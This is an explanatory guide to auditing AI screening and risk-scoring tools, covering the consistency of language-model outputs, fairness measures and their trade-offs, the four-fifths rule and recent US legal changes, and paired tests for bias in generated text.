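A developer can test a hiring tool by measuring its self-consistency, the chance that two retrained models agree about a person. Suppose 90 out of 100 models would reject an applicant and 10 would accept her. Then 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, and self-consistency is 0.82. Two developers who each trained one of these models would have an 18% chance of disagreeing about her. If the models split 50–50, 2,500 pairs disagree and self-consistency falls to 0.49.

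Predictions can be more arbitrary for some groups than for others. In Old Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from US census records, Cooper and colleagues found that predictions were less self-consistent for men than for women. Self-consistency doesn't take the true outcome into account, so all 100 models can agree about someone and be wrong.

This test requires the training data and code, so a developer can run it and act on the result, but an outside auditor usually can't. Cooper and colleagues combine the votes of many models and have the system give no answer when the votes are too divided, which made the remaining predictions more accurate. Someone then has to decide the unanswered cases, and there may be many.

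Employers who use a ready-made language model choose which one to buy rather than retrain it. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models gave different final judgments on 39% of CVs. Some of the models may have been better judges than others, so the disagreement may not all be arbitrary. Even so, the outcome for those applicants would depend on which model the employer picked.

### Identical requests to a language model

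Humantic AI and Crystal gave nearly identical scores when the auditors submitted a CV twice in a row. Language models are often less consistent because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable token and so give the same answer each time.

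The same case may get different answers in practice, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. The lab sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, according to msuiche in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. The answers were the same for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. The main cause is how busy the server is, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. An applicant's result may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

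These rounding differences matter only when the choice between tokens is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they significantly affected probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. A CV tool that answers yes or no should therefore be stable for obvious cases and least stable for borderline applicants. Reasoning models are more vulnerable because they write out long reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a small rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows.

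Many of these differences are only in wording, but some affect the substance. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models perform the same data analysis ten times in each of 48 configurations. Even at temperature zero, some of the estimates led to different conclusions about the research question.

An auditor should test the tool at the temperature the employer will use, even if a temperature of zero would give more consistent results. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that some reasoning models don't accept zero anyway. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can make the answers fully repeatable, though this slowed the model by 34% on average in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Repeatable answers make an audit easier to reproduce, but they do little to help a borderline applicant, who gets the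 same arbitrary answer every time.

### Agents that act differently each time

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Each step is another point where repeated runs of the same task can diverge. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where that setting was available. The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

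Consistency was low for all the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Over two years of new releases, agents had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a problem.

An agent can get the same mark every time it runs a task and still behave differently between runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated clinical tasks, such as ordering a test or a drug, and ran each task five times. It used two small models of the kind a hospital could run itself. At a temperature of 0.7, there were 43 tasks in which the larger model placed an order in at least one run, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. Yet the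 benchmark failed all five runs in 22 of the 43. An auditor therefore has to compare the agent's actions between runs as well as its marks.

The 43 out of 43 also depends on the number of runs. More runs make it more likely that at least one will differ, so a rate from five runs isn't comparable with a rate from three. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which doesn't automatically rise with more runs. It was 78% for this model. The measure applies the idea of self-consistency to repeated runs instead of retrained models.

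Disagreement between runs can also warn of errors. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 runs and found that agents that chose their tools consistently were correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for inconsistent ones. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) used disagreement between runs to predict failures, and its predictions scored between 0.65 and 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A deployer could send the cases with the most disagreement to a human, but would still miss many errors that the agent makes consistently.

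### Wording and order

The next test changes the wording of the instructions but not their meaning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, most agents coped well with simulated technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but some did much worse when the researchers rephrased the task. A recruiter who types "find the best candidates" may therefore get a different shortlist from one who types "select the strongest applicants".

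Before attributing a difference in answers to the wording of a question, an auditor has to know how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) separates the two effects by asking each question in five ways and repeating each version 30 times. The variation among the 30 answers to one version is chance. The researchers then compare the average answers to the different versions, and the differences between these averages mostly reflect the wording. An auditor can use the same design to test whether answers change with the file format, or with the names swapped in to check for bias.

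The order of details in a case can also affect the answer. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) described two job candidates with the same adjectives in a different order and asked models which one to interview. ChatGPT chose the candidate whose good qualities came first 65.5% of the time and the other candidate 31% of the time. Gemini chose each equally often. Claude gave the best answer, refusing every time to choose because the candidates were identical.

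*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) asked language models to choose between two texts and checked whether each choice stayed the same when the texts swapped places. Across 27 sets of comparisons, mostly with older models, position alone decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested longer lists and found that most models favoured options near the top, even when there were 160 options.

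An auditor can submit every pair of CVs in both orders and count a preference only if the model picks the same CV both times. The developer can avoid order effects by having the model score each CV separately, as Chen and Xiao did, although their results show that separate scores can still be unstable.

### Versions that change without notice

A tool that passes all these tests may later give different answers if it runs on another company's language model and that company changes the model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers in *Silent Updates*. All nine offered version names with dates or numbers, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on a fixed version. Only two published a list showing which version a general name, such as "gpt-5", currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one the provider had evaluated.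 Setting the temperature to zero reduces variation within a version but doesn't stop the provider from changing the version.

An auditor can detect many changes to a model without internal access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers used a statistical test to tell whether the averages had changed. They checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them. Hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned these probabilities. The method also can't show whether a change affects anyone.

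The auditor needs test cases from the real task. *RADE* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of cases and calculating the share whose outcome differs between the old version and the new one. The auditor should compare this share with the variation between runs of the same version. If 3% of shortlisting decisions change when the same version runs twice, a 4% difference between versions means little, but a 12% difference needs an explanation.

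*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models the same set of about 100 short tests every day for two weeks in August 2026. The scores varied enough that the top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, frequently swapped places. With one run a day, it is hard to tell a change in the model from ordinary variation. In a July trial, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and OpenAI then announced that it had changed the model. Regular checks belong mainly to monitoring after release, but the auditor needs to save the test cases and original answers before release.

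### How many repeats an auditor needs

The number of repeats depends on what the auditor wants to know. To find out whether one applicant's result is stable, the auditor needs enough runs to see the less common verdict at least once. If that verdict has probability *q* in each run, the chance of seeing it in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ:

| Probability of the less common verdict | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 50 runs |
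|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

If a system's verdict on a case changes one time in ten, five runs will usually miss the change, though five is a common choice in research on agents. Thirty runs will nearly always catch it. Even 50 identical answers don't prove that the verdict never changes.

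For agents that must get a task right every time, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* runs succeed. If the runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Real runs are often not independent. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study in which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when all eight runs had to succeed. If the runs had been independent, the second figure would have been less than 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

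Auditors need a different calculation to decide how many runs an average score requires. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) had a language model rate one photograph of a lecture board 5,000 times, then examined smaller samples of the ratings. The uncertainty in the average shrank with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it always takes four times as many. The researchers saw little benefit beyond about 50 runs. Fifty runs won't suit every task, because a tool with more variable scores needs more runs to reach the same uncertainty.

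*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends choosing the required precision first, then repeating the test until the estimate reaches it or the money runs out. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) warns that a rule to stop where the running average settles close to the final average will always be met, because the two averages are the same number after the last run.

For a whole pool of applicants, testing many CVs a few times is better than testing a few CVs many times. Suppose the auditor runs 2,000 CVs through the tool twice and the shortlisting decision changes for 60 of them. The rate of disagreement is 3%, give or take about 0.75 percentage points. The auditor can then choose some applicants close to the cut-off and run each of their CVs at least 30 times. These runs should be spread over different hours and days, because the server load may be the same for all 30 requests if they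 are sent in the same minute.

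## Measuring unequal treatment of groups

A CV-screening tool can give the same answer to the same CV fifty times and still turn down far more women than men. To check for this, an auditor has to sort the tool's decisions by group and count them. Auditors can count several different things, and whether the tool looks fair can depend on which one they choose.

### Ten people and four kinds of result

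Suppose a court uses a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 and flags anyone with 7 or more as likely to reoffend. Two years later, an auditor finds out what ten of them did:

| Defendant | Score | Flagged? | Reoffended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 8 | Yes | No |
| Carl | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Dina | 6 | No | Yes |
| Emil | 5 | No | No |
| Faye | 5 | No | Yes |
| Gus | 4 | No | No |
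| Hana | 3 | No | No |
| Ivo | 2 | No | No |
| Jo | 1 | No | No |

Ana and Carl are true positives, because the tool flagged them and they reoffended. Ben is a false positive, since the tool flagged him and he stayed out of trouble. Dina and Faye are false negatives, whom the tool missed, and the other five are true negatives. A confusion matrix is a table of these four counts:

| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
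|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Reoffended | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

"Positive" only means that the tool flagged someone. That is bad news for a defendant, but a hospital might flag patients for extra care.

Auditors calculate most fairness measures from this table, once for each group, and then compare the groups. Each measure matches a different person's complaint:

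| Measure | Calculation | Result here | Who would complain if it differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged ÷ everyone | 3/10 = 30% | A group that the tool picks out unusually often or seldom |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not reoffend | 1/6 = 17% | Ben, who did nothing wrong |
| False negative rate | Missed ÷ all who reoffended | 2/4 = 50% | The victim of Dina's next crime, or a sick patient who got no extra care |
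| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 1/3 = 33% | Flagged people in a group whose flags are less reliable |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both have the number of people wrongly flagged as their numerator, which here is one (Ben). The false positive rate divides that number by the six people who stayed out of trouble, giving 1/6, while the false discovery rate divides it by the three people the tool flagged, giving 1/3.

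The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer shortlists 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. This measures the gap that a group complains about when it gets fewer interviews, and an auditor can calculate it without knowing who would have been good at the job.

A score is calibrated if it means the same thing for every group, so that Black and white defendants who score 7 reoffend at the same rate. Without calibration, a judge would have to read a 7 differently depending on the defendant's race. As Chouldechova explained in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a calibrated score can still have unequal false discovery rates. This happens if most flagged people in one group score 7 and most in the other score 10.

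### Why the measures conflict

ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was correct about equally often for both races, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 defendants and confirmed the facts that each side cited.

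To see how this can happen, take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%. Suppose the tool catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of its flags are right in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (80% of these people) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (80% of them correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
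| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B, even though no rule in the tool mentions the groups.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *p* be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are right, which is one minus the false discovery rate. The tool correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that the tool wrongly flags, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who will not reoffend, gives Chouldechova's identity for the false positive rate:

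FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some gap in the error rates was unavoidable once the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

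*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cut-off. It sets three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 reoffend. The average score of reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of non-reoffenders.

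The conflict follows from a little algebra. Call the average score of reoffenders *y* and that of non-reoffenders *x*. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). Two groups with different base rates can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, meaning perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if one of these cases nearly holds. The theorem applies however someone arrives at the scores, so a judge who estimates risk without a computer faces the same conflict.

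### What the impossibility results leave open

These results do not prove that fairness is impossible or that nobody is at fault for a gap in error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not recommend any way to resolve the conflict. The 15-point gap in the example comes from requiring flags to be equally reliable in both groups. Some people would instead prefer a tool that caught 80% of reoffenders and had a 10% false positive rate in both groups, even though its flags would be right 89% of the time in group A and 67% in group B.

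Other solutions are worse. If the developer kept 80% of flags correct and cut group A's false positive rate to 5% to match group B's, the identity implies that the tool would miss 80% of group A's reoffenders. Chouldechova thought that letting the reliability of flags differ might be best in at least some cases. A developer can do this by giving each group its own cut-off, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs by race or sex in US hiring.

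Base rates also don't fully explain a particular tool's unequal treatment of groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

The base rates themselves may be wrong, because the data record reoffending only when the police catch someone. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the gap in base rates reflects policing, and a tool that looks calibrated may be overestimating that group's risk.

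### Choosing a measure from the harm

An auditor should start with what happens to a person when the tool is wrong. If a flag means a longer sentence, the most serious error is to flag someone who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is a natural choice of measure. Chouldechova shows that if a flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate receive more extra punishment on average than those in the other group, and the difference is that fixed amount times the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds 12 months and the gap is 15 percentage points, the difference is 1.8 months. Amsterdam reasoned similarly about wrongful welfare investigations.

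When a flag brings help, the main harm comes from missing someone who needs it. A hospital that offers extra support to flagged patients should therefore compare false negative rates across groups, because a patient who needed support and did not get it has a much stronger complaint than one who got an unnecessary phone call from a nurse.

Hiring is harder to audit because employers never find out how well the people they rejected would have done. This is one reason to compare selection rates, which don't require that information. But an employer could equalise selection rates by carefully choosing the best men and picking women at random. An auditor of the CV tool should therefore also compare rejection rates for applicants whose qualifications are known to be good.

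Calibration matters most when a person reads the score and makes the decision, but it is a weak test by itself. A tool that gave everyone their group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated, yet a judge couldn't use it to distinguish between defendants in the same group.

In the audit plan, the auditor should state which error matters, whom it harms, and why the outcome data can be trusted. The auditor should also state the drawbacks of this choice. For example, an auditor who requires equal false positive rates for groups A and B should write down that flags will be less reliable for group B, and why that is the smaller harm. The people harmed by the choice may disagree, so it helps to ask them before the tests.

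### Fairness to individuals

All these measures are averages, so they offer little to a well-qualified woman whom the CV tool rejected while accepting a less qualified woman. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar individuals should get similar results. Formally, the difference between two people's outcomes must not exceed the distance between them, which is a measure of how much they differ for the task.

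Choosing that distance is difficult. Suppose two engineers have the same degree and ten years' experience, but one took two years off to look after a child. Someone has to decide whether they are similar, which is much the same moral question the auditor began with. The rule may also do nothing about past discrimination. If a group has had worse schools, its members may count as different from everyone else, and the rule then permits treating them differently.

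A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have got the same decision had they belonged to another group. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed this definition in a 2017 paper. Testing for it takes more than changing the name on a CV. If the engineer had been a man, he might never have taken the two years off, so the auditor would have to remove the career break as well. The definition matches what many people mean by discrimination, which is that someone lost a job because of her sex, whether directly or indirectly.

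To apply it, an auditor needs a causal model of how sex affects education, career breaks and everything else on the CV. Nobody can observe the engineer's life as a man, and two causal models can fit the same data but lead to opposite verdicts. Some philosophers also doubt that it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race while keeping the rest of the person the same. In most audits before release, both ideas are more useful for finding cases to examine than for setting a pass mark.

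### The four-fifths rule

The best-known pass mark for group fairness comes from US employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and were not significantly related to job performance. The Court did not require proof that the company meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and Congress added it to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991.

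In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued guidelines on hiring tests with three other federal agencies. The guidelines, printed in the federal code (EEOC, 2024), say that agencies will generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guide to AI hiring tools, gives an example in which 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass a personality test. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5, well below 0.8.

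Under the guidelines, a gap too small to break the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. The EEOC repeated in 2023 that it might not accept a ratio above 0.8 as proof that a tool was lawful.

Courts rely on the rule even less. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Suppose a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.9, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8, but a gap this large would arise by chance far less than once in a million times. Judges also have to decide whom to compare, and the applicants may be the wrong population if some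 potential applicants stayed away.

A low ratio does not settle a case either. The employer can defend the test by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The person suing can then show that the employer refuses to use another test that works as well and excludes fewer people.

Software has spread the number 0.8 well beyond hiring. *fairmodels* (2021), which describes a package for checking models, adopts it as the default limit for every fairness measure but advises users to consider whether another limit would suit their case. The guidelines offer no support for applying 0.8 to error rates. Watkins and colleagues also point out that the ratio changes if the auditor counts rejections instead of selections. If a bank approves 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of approvals is 0.92, but the bank rejects women five times as often.

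### Disparate impact since 2025

The US government has been trying to end disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has since stopped bringing them, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

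The most important document for hiring tools is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the rest of the government on the law. The office concluded in June that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. In the office's view, Title VII forbids only practices whose effects suggest that the employer probably meant to discriminate, and a job requirement is presumed lawful unless it is irrational or arbitrary. The office still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intent.

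In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view. She argues that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and she regards existing civil rights law as one of the few tools for holding employers to account. The underlying disagreement is about whether an unnecessary barrier is wrong in itself or only as a sign of a hidden motive. A CV tool has no motives, and its developer may not know what patterns it has learned, so a test of intent would miss many of the problems that an audit looks for.

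The statute has not changed. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC planned to rescind the 1978 guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the official text of the four-fifths rule and the accepted method of showing that a test is job-related, but rejected applicants and state agencies could still sue. The guidelines were never binding legislation, because the EEOC can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedures, records and reporting.

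Developers now have a harder time fixing a gap that an audit finds. In 2023 the EEOC said that a company could adjust a tool during development to reduce adverse impact, and that the company might be liable if it rejected a less discriminatory version. The Office of Legal Counsel now says that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The safest fix is probably one that also makes the tool better at predicting who can do the job, such as removing a score for unbroken employment when that score is unrelated to job performance. The developer should keep a record of that improvement as the reason for the change.

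### How far chance can move a ratio

Suppose the CV tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.8, so the tool barely passes the four-fifths rule. If it had rejected one more woman, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could matter. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio. If the tool selects *a* of *n*₁ women and *b* of *n*₂ men, the standard error of the logarithm is

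√(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂).

The standard error of the logarithm of the selection-rate ratio is √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100), or about 0.158. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.31, which the auditor adds to and subtracts from the logarithm of 0.8 before converting back. The 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the tool might be selecting women at little more than half the rate of men, or slightly more often than men.

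With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval shrinks to about 0.73 to 0.88. The auditor can be fairly sure that the tool selects women less often, but still can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. Even if the observed ratio were 0.85, from selection rates of 50% and 42.5%, the auditor would need about 2,500 people in each group before the whole interval was above 0.8.

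Comparing error rates takes even more data, because each rate uses only part of the group. If 200 women apply and 20 are well qualified, the false negative rate is calculated from only those 20. If the tool misses five of them, the rate is 25%, with an interval of roughly 11% to 47%.

An auditor needs a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides pass and fail. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), a study of how reliably audits compare a model before and after an update, counts inconclusive audits separately from right and wrong decisions. Someone has to decide in advance how an inconclusive result affects the release. If it counts as a pass, a developer benefits from testing as few people as possible. Requiring the whole interval to be above the limit gives the developer a reason to collect more data, but may delay the release of a fair tool.

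Borderline verdicts can also change for technical reasons. Zhang and Chu repeated fairness audits with the reduced-precision settings that companies commonly use to run models more cheaply. For one set of models, the settings changed six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark, and none of the other 43. With a larger language model, one setting raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so an audit with a limit of five points went from fail to pass. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that the setting made the model fairer, and an auditor who reported only "pass" would hide how small a change had produced that verdict.

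### Small and overlapping groups

Comparing applicants by sex and race separately can miss a problem that affects only a combination of the two. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 white men, 60 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. It selects half of each sex and half of each race, so the impact ratio is 1 for both. But the ratio for Black women compared with white women is 0.67. *Gender Shades* found its largest error rates by looking at such combinations, and the EEOC said in its 2023 guide that an adverse impact on a combined group, such as Asian women, could also break the law.

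Combining characteristics quickly makes the groups small. Two sexes, seven ethnic categories and three age bands make 42 groups, so 1,000 applicants leave an average of 24 in each. If a fair tool selected half of every group in the long run, the lowest selection rate in a sample this size would typically be about 0.4 times the highest by chance alone.

The Bonferroni correction guards against such false alarms but makes real bias in small groups even harder to detect. Getting more data on the groups that matter is better. Before release, an auditor can choose the test cases and include several hundred Black women even if few are likely to apply. After release, the EEOC's guidelines allow an employer with too few applicants to use evidence from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere. If there is still too little data, the auditor should state in the report that they could not assess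 the group, because leaving the group out makes the tool look as if it passed.

### Getting the data

These measurements require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. That is true even if the model never sees anyone's race or sex, though some developers think otherwise. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a scoring rule with no access to group membership can still be biased. A postcode or a gap in employment can stand in for the missing information.

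European law makes ethnic comparisons particularly difficult. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special category data, which organisations may use only under specific exceptions. Sex and age are ordinary personal data. An auditor can therefore usually compare men with women but may have no lawful way to compare ethnic groups, even if ethnic bias is the main worry.

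Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contains an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use special-category data when strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must secure the data, limit who can see it and record why they needed it. They may not give other parties access, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. These conditions protect people from misuse of sensitive information, but they can also stop an outside auditor from checking the developer's results. The 2024 exception did not cover deployers or systems that are not high-risk. The European Commission proposed widening it in November 2025, so auditors need to check the version in force.

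US mortgage lenders have to collect applicants' race and sex, so researchers have millions of public records to study. For most other consumer loans, lenders generally may not ask for this information. Official categories can also fit people badly. The mortgage data that Zhang and Chu used has a racial category called "Joint" for applications from two people of different races, which describes the application better than it describes either person.

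US workforce data may become scarcer. The EEOC voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). Those reports covered employees, not applicants, so auditors could never use them to tell whether a CV tool was fair. A separate proposal matters more to auditors. According to the National Law Review, it would end the duty under the 1978 guidelines to keep records for analysing hiring tests by race, sex and ethnicity.

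Without such records, an auditor can ask applicants to fill in a voluntary form. Many won't, and those who expect discrimination may be the least willing, so the answers can be misleading. Missing answers are also a problem in the bias audits that New York City requires.

Another option is to estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses, though in Europe this can itself count as using special-category data. The method also makes mistakes, and *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines how they affect estimates of false negative rates. The mistakes bias these estimates when they are related to the errors that the auditor is trying to measure. For example, if the method often mislabels Black people who live in mostly white areas, and the tool treats those people better than other Black applicants, the estimate for Black applicants will be wrong. In the study's simulations, a larger sample narrowed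 the range of uncertainty but did not change the size of this bias. According to the study, chance is likely to be the bigger problem for very small groups, such as American Indians and Alaska Natives, who often made up less than 1% of the people in its data, or fewer than 20 people in a sample of 2,000.

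## Testing chatbots and other text generators for bias

Selection rates and error rates suit tools that make yes-or-no decisions. If a language model shortlists CVs, for example, an auditor can compare its selection rates for men and women. But an employer may also use the model to write rejection letters, suggest starting salaries and answer managers' questions about their staff. If it writes a warm rejection letter to one applicant and a curt one to another, the auditor cannot calculate an error rate, because there is no correct letter to compare them with.

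A company that trains a general-purpose model can't foresee everything its customers will do with it, so *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) avoids prescribing fixed targets, such as selection rates within 80% of each other. It recommends publishing what goes into a system and how its outputs vary with its design and inputs, so that people who know the context can judge its fairness later.

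When a text generator's task has no single right answer, auditors can use a paired test, in which they submit two inputs that differ in one feature, such as a name, and compare the outputs. For example, they can see that Laura's letter is colder than Mark's without knowing what a perfect letter looks like. They also don't need data on real people's race or sex, because they can invent the applicants.

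### How to run a paired test

The method comes from labour economics. Researchers sent employers CVs that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names got more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts.

The auditor first chooses tasks that people will give the product. For the CV tool, this means using the employer's own job advertisements, the full instructions the tool sends to the model, and CVs like those the employer receives. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) started from 6,006 real job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each posting. Each pair had one Black and one white candidate, with schools and past employers that suited the area and industry.

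Next, the auditor writes two versions of each CV that differ only in what signals the person's group, usually the name, and checks by computer that nothing else has changed. The auditor then runs every version through the tool several times, since the same request can get different answers, and shuffles the order so that a change in the model during the test can't affect one group more than the other.

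Scoring is easy if the output is a decision or a salary. If it is a letter, the auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as worse treatment, such as leaving out the applicant's achievements, and then count how often it happens. The auditor also has to count refusals separately, because declining to choose between two people is neither fair nor unfair to them.

Finally, the auditor compares the two versions of each CV, because differences in quality between applicants might otherwise hide a small effect of the name.

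### Working out whether the name mattered

Suppose the auditor runs each of 1,000 CVs through the tool twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The decision is the same for 910 of them. For 60, the tool shortlists only the man's version, and for 30, only the woman's. The name therefore seems to have changed 9% of decisions, and the net difference in shortlisting rates is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of men.

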